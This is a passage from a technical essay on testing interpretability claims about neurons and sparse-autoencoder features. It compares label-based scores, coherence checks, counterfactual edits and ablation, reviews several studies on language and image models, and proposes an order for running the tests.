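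The coherence score is the average similarity over all pairs of activating pictures. The dog-and-wheel unit has 60 activating pictures, which form 1,770 pairs. Of these, 1,225 pairs show two dogs, 45 show two wheels and 500 show one of each, so the score is (1,270 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.2) / 1,770 ≈ 0.63. Without the dog unit's 0.80 for comparison, someone could easily mistake 0.63 for the score of a single broad concept. An even mixture of 30 dogs and 30 wheels would score 0.49, so lopsided mixtures are harder to detect with this test than even ones.

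The grass unit's score of 0.80 depends on the encoder treating any two pictures with grass as the same kind. If it treated an empty lawn and a dog on a lawn as different kinds, the score would be 0.68. That low score would correctly raise suspicion, but it would suggest a mixture of concepts instead of a spurious cue.

Editing pictures exposes the grass unit immediately. But if the researcher edits only dog pictures, the dog-and-wheel unit gives the same results as the dog unit, because no wheel appears in them. To find the wheels, the researcher has to start from the pictures that activate the unit and erase any dog in them. Ten pictures still activate it after that. But a test that starts only from activating pictures can't show that the standing-dog unit misses 15 dogs, because those dogs don't activate it. A complete test therefore needs some pictures chosen because they show the concept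 and others chosen because they activate the unit.

Ablation does not separate the units. Zeroing the grass unit lowers the "dog" score on 40 of the 50 dog pictures, while zeroing the standing-dog unit lowers it on only 35. Ranking units by how many dog pictures they affect would put the grass unit ahead.

The labels contained enough information to expose the grass unit. On the 15 pictures that show either a dog or grass but not both, it fires on all five lawns and none of the ten indoor dogs, so its F1 for dogs is 0. Averaging over all 100 pictures hid this. But someone has to suspect grass before picking out those 15 pictures.

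### High scores and weak effects

Several studies have applied a label-based score and another kind of test to the same model, though not always to the same units. In an early one, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked the neuron descriptions that Bills and colleagues had published for the language model GPT-2 XL. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

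For each neuron, a language model wrote sentences containing words or phrases that the neuron's description covered. The team also collected text that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the text that activated the neurons. The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but did not fire on "Thursday" in another.

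The original score was unlikely to catch such errors because only five of its ten passages were random, and five random passages rarely contain a near miss.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons by swapping activations between prompts. If neurons carry the year, giving them their values from "The year after 2000 is" while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should make it answer 2001. The team ranked the neurons in a layer by their descriptions, by how well their activations correlated with the relevant words, and at random, then swapped a growing share from the top of each ranking. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by correlation had far more. In the first layer, the top 20 percent by correlation accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

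This result counts against the descriptions more than against labels in general. The successful ranking also relied on labels, because it compared activations with a record of which words belong to the concept. It had the advantage of using the same inputs as the swap test, but it did find neurons that matter. The team found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way, so even a good label score for one neuron would have been poor evidence that the model used that neuron.

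In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features with better descriptions are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models. Their label-based score measured how often a language model, given a feature's description, correctly predicted whether the feature was active in a passage. To test steering, they amplified a feature while the model answered an instruction. Another language model graded the answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.

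Kendall's τ between the rankings of SAEs by description quality and by steering performance was 0.30, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.42. τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The agreement was stronger among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and indistinguishable from zero among the least sparse. These are averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a particular well-described feature will steer well.

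Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word when amplified. This raised the average steering score on the smallest model from 0.13 to 0.33. The correlation between description quality and the improvement was about zero, and they conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most useful features. That conclusion goes too far, because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's starting score. An SAE that rises from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200 percent, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by 100 percent but ends higher. Description quality could therefore predict the final score even if it doesn't predict the percentage improvement.

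A feature can also respond to only one concept but influence several. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They first computed disentanglement scores, which use the labels to measure whether each feature carries information about only one concept. Every type of SAE tested scored high. Most features responded to a single concept, though each concept was spread over many features.

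They then chose one feature for each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, set it to five times its maximum, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score is

(change in the target) / (sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts),

with every change counted as positive. In 11 of 12 conditions, the average was between 0.25 and 0.33. At 0.25, the unrelated values together moved four times as far as the target. The sum covers several values, so each of them usually moved less than the target did, but a feature for positive sentiment still had clear effects on tense or subject area.

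The features may not be at fault for all of this. Five times the maximum is far outside the normal range. Mueller and colleagues also chose the steering features by their estimated effect on the output, so other features may have followed the concept more closely. And a language model may have learned from ordinary text that fantasy stories are usually in the past tense, in which case even a good fantasy feature would affect tense. Still, the results show that a unit that responds selectively to its inputs doesn't necessarily affect the output selectively, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

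### Labels, edits and ablation on the same features

The closest real counterpart to the four-unit example comes from image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for the SAE features whose firing best reproduced human annotations of each attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird, as measured by F1. They allowed several features per attribute, because one might respond to stripes and another to bellies, and neither would score well alone. They then took pairs of synthetic pictures, edited to differ in one attribute, and checked whether the matched features switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared.

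Across SAEs, the label score and the edit score correlated positively. Both also distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, which the other measures tested did not do reliably. A good match with labels is therefore evidence about how features respond to edits. But wider SAEs matched the labels better and tended to respond less well to the edits.

One likely reason is that a wider SAE offers more features to choose from, so the best match is more often a coincidence or a feature for something that often appears with the attribute. Klotz and colleagues find that having more features to choose from improves the best match even in untrained SAEs, and they subtract that baseline. Another possibility is that features in wide SAEs are narrower, so the edited picture activates a neighbouring feature instead of the matched one. The two average scores are not enough to tell whether the features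 are spurious or narrow.

Ablation and edits can also agree well. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that use SAE features to detect AI-written text. They measured each feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording the change in the classifier's output. Then they gave a language model the feature's description, had it paraphrase the text to remove only that feature, and recorded the change again. If the description is right and the paraphrase removes nothing else, the two changes should match.

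| Texts | Correlation between ablation and paraphrase | Same direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews of scientific papers | 0.69 to 0.81 | 89 to 99% |
| Mixed collection | 0.36 to 0.62 | 60 to 81% |

The weaker agreement on the mixed collection may come partly from the paraphrases. With one classifier, the targeted features changed by 0.25 on average and the other features by 0.22, so the edit was hardly targeted. In the best case, on the peer reviews, the changes were 0.74 and 0.14.

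The label-based score was useful as a filter. When Dugan and colleagues kept only features whose descriptions scored above 0.7, the correlation between ablation and paraphrase rose in all six comparisons, for instance from 0.69 to 0.80, but the share of features that changed the output in the same direction fell in two of them. The setting also makes agreement between ablation and paraphrase more likely, because the final classifier only adds up weighted features. It has no later layers that could compensate for a missing feature, as those in a language model can.

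### Faults that show only between features

All the tests so far examine one unit at a time, but some faults appear only when a researcher compares two features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, which three specialists used to sort the 16,384 features of an SAE on the language model Gemma 2 9B. The tool first shows pairs of features with similar directions, along with their activating examples.

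In one such pair, the first feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second fires on "state". Each description is accurate and each set of examples is coherent, so it only becomes obvious that the first feature doesn't fire on "state" when the two are compared. This looks like feature absorption, and a researcher who relied on the "sta" feature alone would miss one of the most common words it is supposed to cover.

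Kim and colleagues also compared the specialists with a rule that used only automatic scores. To provide a reference for the comparison, one of the researchers sorted 233 features with help from a language model. Of the features with no discernible pattern in their examples, the automatic rule recognised 10 percent and classified 58 percent as well-explained. The specialists' results identified between 67 and 87 percent of them.

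The rule caught 77 percent of the arbitrarily divided concepts, compared with 23 to 44 percent for the specialists, because it flagged every feature that had a close neighbour in direction. Averaged over all five categories, the rule's F1 was 0.36 and the specialists' was 0.37 to 0.41. But each specialist fully judged only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. On the features they judged themselves, the specialists scored 0.60 to 0.65. These figures are rough because the reference reflects one researcher's reading. On these figures, it seems reasonable to use geometry to find suspicious pairs and people to judge them, but there is little reason to trust judgements that a classifier has extended to thousands of other features.

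Two features can also fire on different inputs but do the same thing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this feature sharding and report an example from an SAE on Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and the other on possessive words such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added either direction where both features were inactive, the model's raw score for the word "aim" rose by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

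When an effect is sharded across features, ablating one feature understates how much the model relies on the shared direction. Zeroing the feature for "the", for example, leaves the same effect available after "whose". Sharding also affects naming, because "the word 'the'" may perfectly describe when one of these features fires without describing the effect the two share.

### Where labels do better

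Labels are better at finding a rare second meaning, provided that someone looks at individual disagreements, not only the score. Suppose a unit fires on 990 dogs and 10 wheels. With the same similarities as before, its coherence score is 0.788, compared with 0.800 for a unit that fires only on dogs. An intruder test that shows four activating pictures at a time would include a wheel in only about 4 percent of trials. The unit's F1 score is also nearly perfect, at 0.995. But if every picture has a label, someone can list the activating pictures without a dog and find exactly the ten wheels.

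This works only if the labels cover the inputs on which the unit fires. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of containing neither. On such a sample, the description "Socrates" would predict the feature perfectly, as would any other description that predicts no activation. Sampling from the feature's activations avoids this problem.

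Tests that use labels can also check how strongly a unit activates, which most of the label-free tests ignore. Zhang and Wang show a language model three passages with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them by activation using only a description of the feature. They tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped the medium and high cases. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features. On tests that check only whether a feature fires, it scored higher for at most 22, because both descriptions predict firing on the same inputs.

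For some concepts, such as malignancy in photographs of skin lesions, no suitable change to the input exists. Nobody can reliably edit a malignant lesion into a benign one without changing the rest of the skin, but many of these photographs come with a doctor's diagnosis.

At the other extreme, some concepts are so simple that exact labels are easy to produce. One of the features in the text detectors fires on the word "thorough", and a text search can correctly label every token in a corpus for that word. Replacing "thorough" with "careful" in a paraphrase should stop the feature from firing, and this should not be counted as a failure of invariance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the general point that a feature for a word need not survive the replacement of that word, whereas a feature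 for a grammatical contrast should.

A description can get a perfect score and still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the collection, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. Replacing "Hello" with "Goodbye" in a few sentences would expose the fault. When they had language models turn some of their descriptions into search patterns, about half matched the features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Researchers can use a description to decide what to look for, then edit the text to check whether the description left something out.

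Finally, naming a feature requires labels. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches features from separately trained SAEs and tests whether ablating them has the same effect on the output. Passing that test doesn't show whether both features deserve the same name, and the paper suggests that denser annotations of object parts and textures would help answer that question.

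### An order for testing

It makes sense to start with tests easy enough to run on every unit and save the more demanding ones for units that pass. For a single unit, the order below usually works well.

| Test | A pass supports the claim that | A failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label-based score | the unit's activity agrees with the label on this collection | a wrong or incomplete label |
| 2. Coherence and neighbouring features | the unit doesn't combine very different things in similar amounts | a mixture, a broad concept, or a concept divided between features |
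| 3. Concept-preserving changes | the unit responds to the concept in all the forms tested | a narrow unit, or changes that damaged the concept |
| 4. Counterfactual edits | the unit responds to the concept rather than to the companions that were edited | a spurious or polysemantic unit |
| 5. Ablation | this output depends on the unit for these inputs | a unit that the model doesn't use, or one that other parts can replace |

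A label-based score comes first because it uses activations that researchers have often stored already, and because it provides a hypothesis for the later tests. Researchers should score a rule that ignores the description in the same way, since such rules have sometimes outperformed the language models that read it. It also helps to report both how often the unit fires on inputs that the description covers and how often it does not fire on similar inputs just outside it. *From Input to Output* (2026) combines these two rates into a harmonic mean, but its stricter criterion requires each to reach 0.8. Rates of 1.00 and 0.67 have a harmonic mean of 0.80 but fail the stricter criterion, because the unit fires on a third of the inputs where it should not.

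Coherence scores need an encoder but no new runs of the model, so they are also practical for thousands of units. Human inspection is too slow at that scale. The specialists in the *DECODE* study took between half a minute and just over a minute per judgement. At 0.8 minutes each, going through 16,384 features once would take about 218 hours. People's time is better spent on the units someone intends to make a claim about and the neighbours whose directions are most similar to theirs.

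From the third step on, every test needs new inputs or new runs. Concept-preserving changes take less work than edits, because a program or a language model can produce hundreds of them without supervision, and a person then checks a sample. They are worth running even when the label score is excellent, since Tian and colleagues found 82 features that were well described but insensitive. With edits, the researcher has to check that each one changed the right thing, and has to make control edits as well. At a minute per picture, checking 100 edits and 100 controls takes more than three hours for a single unit.

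Ablation needs little human time and can take less effort than careful editing. With 500 prompts, one unit and 20 control features, it takes 500 ordinary runs and 10,500 altered ones, a modest amount of computing for a small model. It still belongs last when the claim is that a unit tracks a concept, because how to interpret a drop in the "dog" score depends on whether the unit responds to dogs or to grass. If the question is only whether a unit matters for some output, ablation can come first.

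A claim based on an ablation also has to state which inputs were used. Hoang and colleagues distinguish features that carry a fixed piece of information from features that support the same operation on whatever information the context supplies. A feature that helps the model copy a name would promote "Mary" in one prompt and "John" in another. A researcher who tested only prompts about Mary could mistake it for a Mary feature, and one who averaged its effect on "Mary" over many prompts could conclude that it does nothing.

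Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence in a similar way. They rate support for a feature's description as weak if it rests only on selected activating examples, moderate if the description correctly predicts unseen examples, and stronger if it succeeds on near misses and counterexamples. For a claim about the feature's role in the model, a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is only moderate support. Stronger support also requires editing the concept in the input, controlling for the SAE's reconstruction error, and checking for other routes through the model. By this standard, a unit that passes only the first and fifth tests has moderate support at best, and the grass unit could be such a unit.

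Failing a test is often a reason to rename a unit rather than discard it. Relabeling the grass unit "grass" raises its F1 on the 100 pictures from 0.84 to 1.00, and relabeling the standing-dog unit "standing dog" raises its F1 from 0.82 to 1.00. But a researcher who picks a new label because it fits these pictures can't use the same pictures as evidence for it. The researcher has to repeat the tests, starting from the first, on new pictures that include lawns with no animals and standing animals that are not dogs.
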